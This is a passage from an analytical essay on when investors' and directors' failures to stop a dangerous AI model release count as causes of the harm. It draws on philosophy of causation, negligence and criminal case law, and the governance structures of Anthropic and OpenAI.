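| Party | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Each investor, if either can stop the release | 0 | 1 |
| Each investor, if both must object | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each director in a 7–0 vote | 3 | 1/4 |
| Each majority director in a 5–2 vote | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each majority director in a 4–3 vote | 0 | 1 |
| The shipowner | 0 | 1 |

The majority's degrees of responsibility add up to 4 in a 4–3 vote and to 7/4 in a 7–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the measure does not behave like a probability, even though it runs from 0 to 1. It therefore would not show a court how to divide a payment among the directors.

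The result also depends on whom we count as a party. If the fund that appoints two directors controls both votes, we can treat the pair as a single variable. Only two other directors would then need to switch to make the fund's votes decisive, so its degree at 7–0 is 1/3.

On this measure, the shipowner is four times as responsible as a director who voted for the release in a 7–0 vote. The measure reflects how close the outcome came to depending on one party. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, which they say moral responsibility would have to take into account, so they would not treat the comparison as a judgment of either party's conduct. The measure also cannot answer the objection that the shipowner should not count at all.

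They define "degree of blame" separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it believes before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, the one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A director who votes for the release, thinking that a 7–0 vote and a 4–3 vote are equally likely, has a degree of blame of ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. This remains 5/8 even if the vote turns out to be unanimous.

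Chockler and Halpern also consider a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Given his actual beliefs, his degree of blame for a patient's death is 0. A lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger and tested for it, and given the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. The same question arises for a veto holder that left the lab's notice unopened. Which beliefs to use depends on whether it was supposed to read the notice, and the lab's equation does not include that information.

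### Responsible without being a cause

On Sartorio's view, an investor in the joint veto case could be responsible for the harm even if neither investor's silence caused it. In her example, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press buttons A and B at the same moment. Both know what they are supposed to do, and they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine replaces the second worker and is set to press button B, but the button jams, and the first worker again fails to press A.

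Her argument runs:

1. When both workers fail to act, the first worker is responsible for the explosion.
2. When button B jams, the first worker's failure to press A does not cause the explosion.
3. If that failure is not a cause when button B jams, it is not a cause when the second worker fails to press it.
4. Nothing else the first worker did or failed to do caused the explosion.
5. So the first worker is responsible for the explosion without having caused it.

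Sartorio defends premise 1 by arguing that without it, each worker's wrong would excuse the other's, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly. Premise 3 rests on the idea that it makes no causal difference whether a person or a machine was in the other room. If my rock and another rock hit a window together, whether I caused the window to break does not depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other rock.

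Sartorio defends premise 2 by asking what would follow if it were false. The first worker's failure would be a cause because pressing A would have prevented the explosion if B had worked. By the same reasoning, the would-be rescuer on the beach with the sharks would be a cause of the drowning, because swimming out would have saved the child if there had been no sharks. Sartorio also once went to work in Wisconsin without an umbrella, and a friend's plant died in Argentina. The plant would have lived if she had taken an umbrella and an acquaintance had been disposed to fly to Argentina and water it whenever she took one. Leaving the umbrella at home would then be a cause of the plant's death, and almost any omission would be a cause of almost anything that came after it.

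On Sartorio's view, the workers' failure to *both* press their buttons caused the explosion. That failure occurs whenever at least one of them doesn't press, and the explosion happens in exactly those cases. She compares it to not clapping after a concert, which makes a neighbour think her rude. Moving only one hand would not have prevented his opinion, and her failure to move both caused it. She concludes that we are responsible for an outcome when we are responsible for something that caused it, even if that cause is not our own act or omission. Each worker is responsible for the joint failure, and so for the explosion.

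Halpern and Pearl don't allow causes of this "at least one of them" kind. They think that once we know all the facts, we can say which of the alternatives was the cause, though they admit they have no strong intuition about it. On Halpern's modified definition, the cause is that *both* workers failed.

That definition also gives the best reply to Sartorio. Each worker's failure is part of a cause, and a defender of the usual view can say that responsibility requires no more causation than this. It doesn't matter that the failure is also part of a cause when button B jams, because causation is only necessary for responsibility. Something else, such as the second worker's wrongdoing, can explain why the first worker is responsible in one case and not in the other. The normality ranking then handles the umbrella case by excluding possibilities in which people are bizarrely disposed to fly to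 Argentina. Halpern uses the same method for a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned. On the modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause of the drinker's survival unless we require the possibility in which someone poisons the drink to be at least as normal as what happened.

The reply doesn't resolve the shark case. A beach without hungry sharks is at least as normal as a beach with them, so staying on the sand would still be part of a cause of the child's death. A defender has to accept this and add that the person on the beach is not to blame. This seems acceptable, since otherwise neither worker's failure was even part of what caused an explosion that the two of them could have prevented.

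If each of the two investors had a duty to object, then on both views neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other's silence. But suppose the second investor tried to object, and a fault in the lab's system lost its message. The first investor is then in the position of the worker whose colleague's button jams. Sartorio would hold the first investor responsible for not trying to stop the release, but not for the harm.

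### When only one party had the duty

Suppose the first investor had a duty to object to dangerous releases, while the second was free to object or stay silent. If either could have stopped the release alone, we can judge each silence separately by considering the possibility in which only that investor objects. The first silence is a cause on all the norm-based accounts. The second is a cause on McGrath's account but not on the categorical claim, and the same is true for any veto holder who is free to stay silent.

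If the harm would have been prevented only if both investors objected, the normality ranking cannot distinguish between their silences, because each is judged against the same possibility. If that possibility is at least as normal as what happened, both silences count as causes, even that of the investor with no duty to object. If it is less normal, perhaps because the second investor had promised its own backers never to interfere with releases, neither silence counts, although one of them breached a duty. The ranking also cannot distinguish between the directors in a 7–0 vote if only the director who chairs the safety committee had a duty to vote against the release. Stopping it would have taken four votes against, and whichever other director we are judging, the chair could have cast one of the remaining three. The chair's duty therefore makes the relevant possibilities more normal for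 every director.

On McGrath's account, neither investor's silence is a cause, because neither objection would have prevented the harm. The categorical claim does better. Combined with the original Halpern-Pearl definition, it implies that only the investor that breached its duty is a cause, which is probably what most people would say. Sartorio's view is harder to apply. She argues that the workers are responsible because the explosion depended entirely on their bad behaviour, but the harm at the lab depended partly on a permitted silence. The first investor could argue that the second investor's silence was like a jammed button.

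This argument fails if the second investor would have followed the first. In that case V₂ = V₁, and the equation for the joint veto becomes H = R(1 − V₁). The harm then depends on the first investor's silence alone, so that silence is a cause even on the but-for test. Likewise, a director in a 7–0 vote is a cause if voting against would have led three colleagues to do the same. In a dispute over a joint power, letters or minutes that show how the other parties would have reacted to an objection may therefore matter as much as the duties in the agreement.

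## How law and business standards select the omissions that count

Courts hold some people liable for failing to act, but not everyone who could have helped. In negligence, the part of tort law that compensates people for harm done by carelessness, duty and causation are separate questions, so the limits courts set on liability don't show that an omission is a cause only if there was a duty to act.

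### Duty, breach and causation

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that:

1. the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care;
2. the defendant breached it;
3. the harm would not have happened but for the breach;
4. the harm falls within the scope of the defendant's liability, and so is not too remote, for example.

Suppose the victims of the lab's release sue the retired shipowner. The harm would not have happened if he had paid the lab to wait, but he owed the victims no duty to pay, so the claim fails at the first step. The court can dismiss the claim without deciding whether his inaction was a cause, and even a judge who agreed with Lewis that his inaction was a cause could dismiss it.

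The veto holder's agreement with the lab requires it to read the lab's notices and object to dangerous releases, but that promise does not automatically create a duty of care to the public. If the court finds that the veto holder also owed a duty to the people at risk, leaving the notice unopened for ten days was a breach. If the lab's test report also showed the danger, a careful holder would have objected and the harm would not have happened, so the claim passes the third step.

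If the report mistakenly showed no danger, the claim fails at that step, because a careful holder would have read the notice and stayed silent, and the harm would have happened anyway. The harm still depended on the holder's silence, since an objection would have prevented it, but not on the breach.

The English criminal case of *Dalloway* (1847) depended on a similar point. A man was driving a cart without holding the reins when a child ran in front of it and died. The jury could convict him only if using the reins properly would have saved the child. In *Strong v Woolworths Ltd* (2012), Woolworths was at fault for lacking an adequate system for inspecting and cleaning a floor on which a shopper slipped. The High Court of Australia had to consider whether such a system would have prevented the fall.

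Duty is not part of the but-for test, but it helps determine which omission the court tests. Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, accepts that judges need norms to describe the event and the outcome before they ask whether one caused the other. He gives the example of a drug user who died after a binge that included heroin. The user might have died without the heroin, but his death did depend on his taking prohibited drugs.

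### Where duties to act come from

Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren't Special*, finds that a version of the problem of profligate causes arises in criminal law, because each person fails to prevent limitless harms. She uses "omission" only for failures that go against a moral or social expectation, and calls the much larger class of things people don't do "not-doings".

Babcock, in *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, lists seven sources of a duty to act in American criminal law. Several also appear in English criminal law and in tort:

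- contract, as when a railway employs someone to close a gate;
- a relationship, such as that of parent and child, husband and wife, or captain and passenger;
- taking on the care of someone who needs it;
- creating a danger, as when someone accidentally starts a fire;
- owning or occupying land that other people visit;
- control over someone else who may do harm;
- a "Good Samaritan" law that requires people to help others in distress.

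In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), Lord Toulson described two main exceptions to tort law's rule against liability for omissions. One applies to defendants who control the person who does the harm, and the other to those who have assumed a responsibility to protect the victim.

The veto holder might owe a duty because of its contract, its control over the release or a responsibility it assumed. None of these applies to the shipowner. A Good Samaritan law might impose a duty on the shipowner, but such laws usually require only easy help, not help that costs a fortune.

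Babcock argues that a person is liable for an omission only if something they did earlier was a but-for cause of the harm. Parents have a duty to feed their child, for example, because their earlier choices shaped the child's whole life. On this view, the veto holder differs from the shipowner because it acted earlier by accepting the veto. But accepting the veto was a but-for cause only if the harm would not have happened otherwise, perhaps because the lab would have given the veto to a more careful investor. If nobody else would have taken it, accepting it made no difference, and Babcock would have to find another earlier act, such as funding the lab, to hold the veto holder liable.

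Greasley compares two English cases to show that courts have to select which acts count as causes, as well as which omissions do. In *Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had freely chosen to inject. In *Evans* (2009), a woman supplied heroin to her sister, saw that her sister was dying of an overdose and did not call an ambulance in time. The supplier was guilty of manslaughter because she had helped to create the danger and so had a duty to get help.

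An investor's money may be as necessary to a model's release as the supplier's heroin was to the overdose. But on the reasoning in *Kennedy*, the lab's free and informed decision to release the model would break the causal chain between the funding and the harm. The investor might still be responsible for failing to stop the release if it had a duty to do so. On the reasoning in *Evans*, funding might help create that duty, although buying shares in a lab is much further removed from the danger than handing someone heroin.

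### Courts that put norms into causation

Some courts have used norms to decide what counts as a cause. In *March v Stramare* (1991), a drunk, speeding driver hit a truck parked at night in the centre lane of a six-lane road with its hazard lights on. All the judges of the High Court of Australia held the truck driver liable, but they disagreed about how to decide whether he had caused the drunk driver's injuries.

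Chief Justice Mason, supported by two other judges, preferred "common sense" to the but-for test and held that deciding causation necessarily involves value judgements and policy. Justice McHugh applied the but-for test. He said that if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's negligence, neither logic nor a theory of causation could show that the negligence was not a cause. In his view, a court could then excuse the defendant only by making a value judgement about legal responsibility.

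Under McHugh's approach, the shipowner's inaction is a cause of the harm at the lab, but the court excuses him from paying damages because he had no duty. A judge following Mason's approach could also excuse him, by holding that his inaction is not a cause as a matter of common sense.

Mason gave three kinds of case that he thought the but-for test could not handle:

- A taxi driver speeds and a falling tree hits the taxi, which would have been somewhere else if he had kept to the limit.
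- A careless defendant injures a man's leg, and the man then hurts himself by going down a steep staircase without help.
- Two acts occur together, and either would have been enough for the harm.

Edelman (2014), in *Unnecessary Causation*, defends the but-for test. He thinks the taxi and staircase cases raise the question of how far liability should extend once causation is established. In the third kind of case, he denies that either act is a cause, but he allows courts to impose liability anyway if they can justify it. He would say the same about the joint veto, so a court would have to justify holding either investor liable.

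Edelman also objects that common sense is not a legal test and that people often disagree about what it says. In *March* itself, the High Court disagreed with the South Australian court below. His criticism is persuasive, because a judge who says only that the shipowner is "not a cause" has left out what distinguishes the shipowner from the veto holder, namely that the shipowner had no duty.

Australian legislation has since moved towards McHugh's approach. In New South Wales, the Civil Liability Act 2002 separates the question of whether negligence was a necessary condition of the harm from the question of whether the defendant's liability should extend to it. Edelman notes that the High Court has held that the first question is simply the but-for test. But Mason's approach has survived in some areas. Dietrich (2025) cites a Western Australian appeal decision from 2020 that still relied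 on *March*, and judges may also direct juries in criminal cases to use common sense.

The High Court of Australia's *Chappel v Hart* (1998) shows how closely duty and causation can be connected. A surgeon did not warn a patient that an operation might damage her voice, and it did. According to one judgment, when someone breaches a duty and the risk that gave rise to it comes about, that is "often the beginning and the end of the inquiry" into causation. The simpler explanation is that the duty is evidence of causation, not that it makes the omission a cause. The duty exists because performing it tends to prevent that kind of harm, so when someone breaches it and the harm follows, the breach probably made a difference.

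The strongest example of a norm within causation is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hughes* (2013). Hughes was driving his family home in a camper van, steadily and within the speed limit, when a car crossed to his side of the road and hit the van. Its driver, Dickinson, had taken heroin and was overtired after a series of 12-hour night shifts. He died of his injuries. Hughes could not have avoided the collision, but he had neither insurance nor a full driving licence. Prosecutors charged him with causing a death by driving while uninsured and without a full licence, an offence that carries up to two years in prison.

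The collision would not have happened if Hughes had stayed at home, but the court held that this was not enough to make him a cause of the death. If it were, a woman who asked a neighbour to collect her husband from the station would have caused the husband's death if he died in a crash on the way home. And if Dickinson had hit a tree instead, no one would say that planting the tree caused his death. The court held that a driver causes a death in the required sense only if something in the driving is "open to proper criticism" and contributes more than minimally to the death. For example, if a driver doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone could have stopped in time at 30, the speeding would be one cause of the death.

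Not every breach makes someone a cause of harm. Hughes broke the law by driving without insurance, but this was not a fault in the way he drove. The court's requirement would also exclude a veto holder whose only wrong was filing its annual accounts late. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, by contrast, people treated agents who had broken an irrelevant rule as more of a cause.

*Hughes* resembles the categorical claim more than McGrath's proposal because it requires the conduct itself to be faulty. A veto holder that stays silent because the test report mistakenly shows no danger has done nothing open to criticism, so under a similar requirement its silence would not be a cause. But *Hughes* is weak evidence for any general theory of causation, because the court was interpreting the words "causes the death of another person by driving". It said that the meaning of causation depends heavily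 on context and that Parliament could have chosen a stricter rule. It interpreted the words narrowly because a conviction would label someone a killer.

In negligence, a court can excuse a careful driver by finding that he breached no duty. The offence in *Hughes* did not require careless driving, so the court had little besides the word "causes" to protect him. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, thinks the court was wrong to use the word this way. In his view, Hughes's driving was a cause of the death because the momentum of his van contributed energy to the fatal collision, and Parliament is to blame if that result is unjust.

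### When someone else could have intervened

Simester distinguishes three forms of causation. Direct causation is a chain of physical reactions, such as a stabbing that leads to fatal blood loss. Indirect causation connects separate chains. In a New Zealand case, a man left an unconscious woman on a beach below the tide line, and she drowned when the tide came in. He did not make the tide rise, but her death was a foreseeable result of leaving her there. The third form covers omissions and other failures to intervene, which matter causally because they let a chain of events continue.

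This account is narrower than the but-for test in some cases. In *Morby* (1882), a father did not get medical treatment for his son, who died of smallpox. Suppose treatment would only have delayed the boy's death from smallpox by a day. If the but-for test is whether he would still have died when he did, the father's omission is a cause. Simester says it is not, because the disease would still have killed him.

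The same reasoning applies to a veto that can only delay a release, for example by a week. On Simester's account, the veto holder's silence is a cause of the harm if the lab would have used that week to find and repair the fault, but not if the same fault would have done the same harm a week later.

But the account does not exclude the shipowner, whose payment would have broken the chain completely. Simester acknowledges that people constantly fail to interrupt chains of events, and that they would be responsible for all the results if responsibility did not require a duty to intervene. So although he counts some omissions as causes, he still needs a norm to avoid holding too many people responsible.

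He also argues that one person's failure to intervene cannot relieve another of causal responsibility. Suppose a poisoned man reaches hospital, where the doctor diagnoses him correctly but forgets to give him the antidote. Both the poisoner and the doctor cause his death. The doctor's failure cannot break the causal chain that began with the poison, because she is blamed for failing to break it. Similarly, the lab could not use the veto holder's failure to object to deny that it caused the harm.

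Stark (2025) criticises both parts of this view in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*. He first asks why omissions belong to causation at all if they cannot be links in direct chains. Ordinary language does not settle this, because people may say that someone caused a harm when they mean that the person should answer for it. A duty does not turn an omission into a cause either. Stark's duty to feed his cat makes no physical contribution to the cat's hunger, though the duty may be a reason to hold him responsible for that hunger.

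Stark thinks the best argument that absences can be causes is Schaffer's, which is that if they cannot, even a gunman does not cause his victim's death. But if some absences are part of such a clear case of direct causation, Simester cannot confine them to a third category. Schaffer's argument shows that some omissions must be causes but not which ones, so it does not help distinguish the veto holder from the shipowner.

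Stark's second criticism concerns a doctor who refuses to treat a stabbing victim because the two are enemies. The victim dies of an infection that antibiotics would have cured. Simester would say that the attacker caused the death and that the doctor's refusal cannot change this. Stark replies that even if Simester is right about causation, a court could still ask whether it is fair to hold the attacker responsible for the death. German criminal lawyers already treat this question as separate from causation. The doctor's refusal could then relieve the attacker of responsibility for the death without breaking the causal chain.

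Stark expects this to happen rarely. The person who did not intervene must have had a legal duty to intervene, and the failure must have been either unforeseeable or a free, deliberate and informed choice. An investor that forgets to open a notice would not relieve the lab of responsibility, because such carelessness is foreseeable. The lab would have a better argument if the investor had read the report, understood the danger and deliberately broken its promise to object. Even then, the lab had its own test results and chose to go ahead, so it is hard to see why the investor's wrong should excuse it.

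### Causing, contributing and being linked

Investors also face standards that can't be enforced the way tort and criminal law can. The most widely used are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They apply to harms to human rights, including the right to life, and distinguish three ways a business can be involved in such harms. Under their commentary, a business's activities include omissions as well as actions.

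| Involvement | Example at the lab | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The lab releases the model. | Stop or prevent the harm and help to put it right. |
| Contributing | An investor presses the lab to release the model before testing is complete. | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm and help to put the harm right. |
| Directly linked | An investor owns shares in the lab but has not contributed to the harm. | Seek to prevent or reduce the harm. It need not provide a remedy itself. |

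The third category does not require causation. The shareholder with 0.1% of the votes, which the but-for test excludes, is linked to the harm through its shares. The shipowner could have stopped the release, but he is not linked because he has no business relationship with the lab. The Principles call the ability to change a wrongdoer's practices "leverage", and they say a business should use its leverage where it is already involved, which requires more than having enough money to influence a stranger.

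OECD guidance for institutional investors, published in 2017, applies these categories to shareholdings. It normally treats a minority shareholder as linked to the harms a company causes, rather than as causing or contributing to them. But an investor may contribute if, for example, it has significant managerial control. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also require a contribution to be substantial, which means it must cause or encourage another company to do the harm, or make it easier for that company to do so. Minor or trivial contributions do not count.

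The UN human rights office said in 2017 that inaction could move a bank from "linked" to "contributing". If a bank knows that a client is harming people and over time fails to take reasonable steps, it may eventually be helping the harm to continue. Reasonable steps include raising the problem with the client's board, persuading other banks to join in, and making further loans conditional on a solution. The OECD likewise says in its general guidance of 2018 that a business's relationship to a harm can change, depending partly on what the business does to reduce the risk.

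The UN office was discussing banks and their clients, but the same reasoning could apply to investors, who can also raise problems with a board and refuse further money. An investor that learned of repeated dangerous releases and never used its veto would resemble the bank in this example. It is less clear that a veto holder contributes to harm by leaving one notice unopened for ten days. The UN office describes a bank's continued failure to act after it knows of a problem, although under the OECD's guidance, what a business should have known also matters.

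Under these standards, what an investor is supposed to do helps determine how it is involved in a harm. A linked investor is already supposed to use its influence, and if it persistently fails to do so, its inaction can count as a contribution. This resembles McGrath's view, except that the investor's responsibility to act comes from its business relationship with the lab and does not depend on whether acting would have prevented the harm. The standards also avoid the circularity objection, because we can establish that relationship before deciding whether the investor contributed.

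### Inside or outside the idea of a cause

These practices show that duty can determine which omissions matter without being part of causation. A negligence court can treat both the veto holder's silence and the shipowner's as causes, then hold only the veto holder liable. A court that follows *Hughes* can reach the same result by saying that the shipowner caused nothing. The UN and OECD standards use norms to distinguish a contribution from a mere link. Lewis and McGrath can each explain why the law excludes bystanders, so the exclusion supports neither of them.

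Negligence law offers a clearer way to decide who should pay. A critic of the veto holder must identify the duty, the breach and the difference the breach made, and the veto holder can dispute each separately. If a court combines all three in one judgement about what caused the harm, it is harder to tell whether the parties disagree about the lab's procedures or about what investors owe the public.

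The choice matters most when a legal rule depends on causation alone. Suppose a legislature imposed liability on anyone who "causes serious harm through the release of an AI model", without mentioning duty or fault. Under the but-for test, the shipowner and the other 2,999 outsiders would be liable along with the lab. A court could avoid this result by reading a norm into "causes", as the UK Supreme Court did in Hughes, but the legislature could avoid it more openly by stating who has a duty to stop a dangerous release.

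## Which investors in AI labs have a power and a duty to intervene

In the lab case, the veto holder can stop a release with one message, and its agreement states when it must do so. Real investors have only the powers that their shares and contracts give them, and these may not cover how a lab trains or releases its models. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about who controls it when it reorganised in October 2025, as did Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

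### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, as Revell reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

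*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of common stock in detail.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
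| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

None of these classes gives an investor the right to approve the training or release of a model, however many shares the investor buys. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board runs the company, and shareholders vote mainly on directors and major changes to the company.

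Public investors cannot outvote the founders even on those matters. They decide the outcome only if the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, because the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

Anthropic's largest outside investors have less formal power than someone who buys a single share on the Nasdaq. Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), but neither stake comes with a general vote. At the offer price, each stake was worth more than $100 billion.

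The exception for votes that the law requires applies when a change to the company's charter would harm the rights of a class of shares, because Delaware law lets that class vote separately on the change. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%. If every other holder approved such a change, neither could block it alone, but together they could, like the two investors who must both object to stop the lab's release. But this joint veto protects only the terms of their shares and does not extend to Anthropic's models.

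### The founders and the trust

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that each of Anthropic's founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. So no founder controls the 50.1% alone. The first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share in a later draft, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

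The share lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but it does not let them order a halt to a release. Their direct power over releases comes from their jobs, since Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. A founder who lets a dangerous release go ahead does so mainly as a manager, not as an investor.

The trust is a shareholder but hardly an investor, because its share carries no claim on Anthropic's profits. It does not set the company's strategy or run its daily business, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit. To stop a release, the trustees would need directors who agreed with them. Their four directors could outvote the other three, but only if all four voted together. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director, but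 a halt would still need the new director's vote.

Whether a harm depends on the trust's inaction is therefore partly a question of how much time the trustees have to act. If a release were ten days away, they might not be able to replace a director and get a board decision in time. If Anthropic planned a series of dangerous releases over a year, the trustees would have plenty of time, and the later harms would more plausibly depend on their failure to act.

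Other people may be able to override the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described such a power as a "kill switch" for investors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders can now override the trust without Amazon, Google or public investors.

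### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, from a campaign highly critical of the company, accepts that these conditions left the Foundation in control.

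The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake after the restructuring, about 27% to the Foundation's 26%, but it does not choose the board.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the closest real counterpart to the veto holder in the lab case. In September 2024, the technology reporter Jay Peters described OpenAI's plan to make it an independent board committee with authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Under the conditions agreed in 2025, the committee kept this authority, which extends to halting a release. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the for-profit company.

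Critics doubt the committee's independence. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The other nine have to pursue the Foundation's mission in one role and consider investors' returns in the other. The overlap also makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because a director who learns of a danger in one role knows about it in the other.

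Microsoft and SoftBank, both large investors in OpenAI, have had power over its corporate form. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and SoftBank made part of its 2025 funding conditional on the restructuring. The published terms do not require OpenAI to get either investor's consent before training or releasing a model.

### What the UK competition authority found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers, has examined whether large technology companies gained influence over AI labs. The lowest level of control in UK merger law is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy but not dictate it.

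In March 2025, the authority found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. Since Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, there was no new merger to review. In November 2024, the authority decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It had closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic two months earlier because the partnership did not meet the thresholds for business size or market share.

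These decisions came before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing, and they concern competition, not safety. Still, the Microsoft finding makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have listened if Microsoft had objected to a release, although the harm depends on Microsoft's silence only if OpenAI would actually have stopped the release. The finding is also evidence that Microsoft has what the UN Guiding Principles call leverage, which a business linked to a harm is supposed to use.

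### Powers over the company and powers over its models

No outside investor in Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known to have a veto over the training or release of models. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to block mergers, new share issues and charter changes, because these can reduce the value of their stakes or their voting power. A dangerous model can also reduce the value of their stakes, but managers and the board usually make the decisions about models.

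This conclusion is firmer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the important rights attached to them, while OpenAI can keep most of its contracts private. Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed advanced models before release. The board is the closest known case of an outside investor taking part in release decisions, but its existence does not show that Microsoft could block a release by itself, or that it can now.

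An investor can also get its way without a formal right. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The episode is good evidence that investors can help change a lab's decision, but weaker evidence that any one of them could do it alone. Many of the staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft's pressure might have failed without that threat. One successful campaign also does not make investor pressure a normal way of stopping a release. The normal proposal counts an omission as a cause only if the missing act is a normal way of preventing the harm. Under that proposal, Microsoft's silence about a release would count as a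 cause only if some further standard, such as a contract or an established practice of consulting Microsoft, made its intervention normal.

### What directors are supposed to do

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which the state's courts developed from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they consciously ignore that system's warnings, but ordinary carelessness is not a breach.

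In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. It did so because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that sells only food. Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier lab. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL.

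Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the public whom a model might harm. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue to enforce this balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring are stricter in one respect, because they require its company directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

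A duty that victims cannot enforce can still matter to causation, because both norm-based tests accept standards other than a duty of care to the victim. If Anthropic's directors ignored a report of a serious danger and the harm depended on their inaction, that inaction would be abnormal, and a board decision to stop would have been a normal way to prevent the harm. Both tests would then allow their inaction to count as a cause, even if a court dismissed the victims' claim for damages.

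### What shareholders are supposed to do

A shareholder that controls a company has some duties to it. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a controlling shareholder who votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company or the other shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. But a controller is generally free to refuse to vote for a change. These duties restrain what a controller does and rarely require it to step in, so they would not by themselves make it abnormal for Anthropic's founders to leave the Class F share unused. The founders who are directors or officers also have oversight duties in those roles.

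The trust is different because its purpose, as Anthropic describes it, is "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Trustees who knew that the board was repeatedly approving dangerous releases and left its members in place would be failing to serve that purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is suited to this work and thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Their backgrounds may affect how well they would judge a model's dangers, but the trust's purpose still gives them a reason to consult people who can judge those dangers well.

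Shareholders without control can usually vote as they like, or not at all. Someone with a few Anthropic shares has no duty to oppose a release, and neither does Amazon merely because it owns 14.7% of the company. Fund managers owe duties to their own clients, but these usually concern the clients' money. If a fund appoints directors to a lab's board, those directors owe duties to the lab, but the fund does not take on those duties by choosing them.

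### Contracts and published promises

An investor can take on further duties by contract, and a commercial contract may give it more power to intervene than its shares do. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with both money and computing. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A supplier could delay a training run by withdrawing a large part of that capacity, without needing a shareholder vote.

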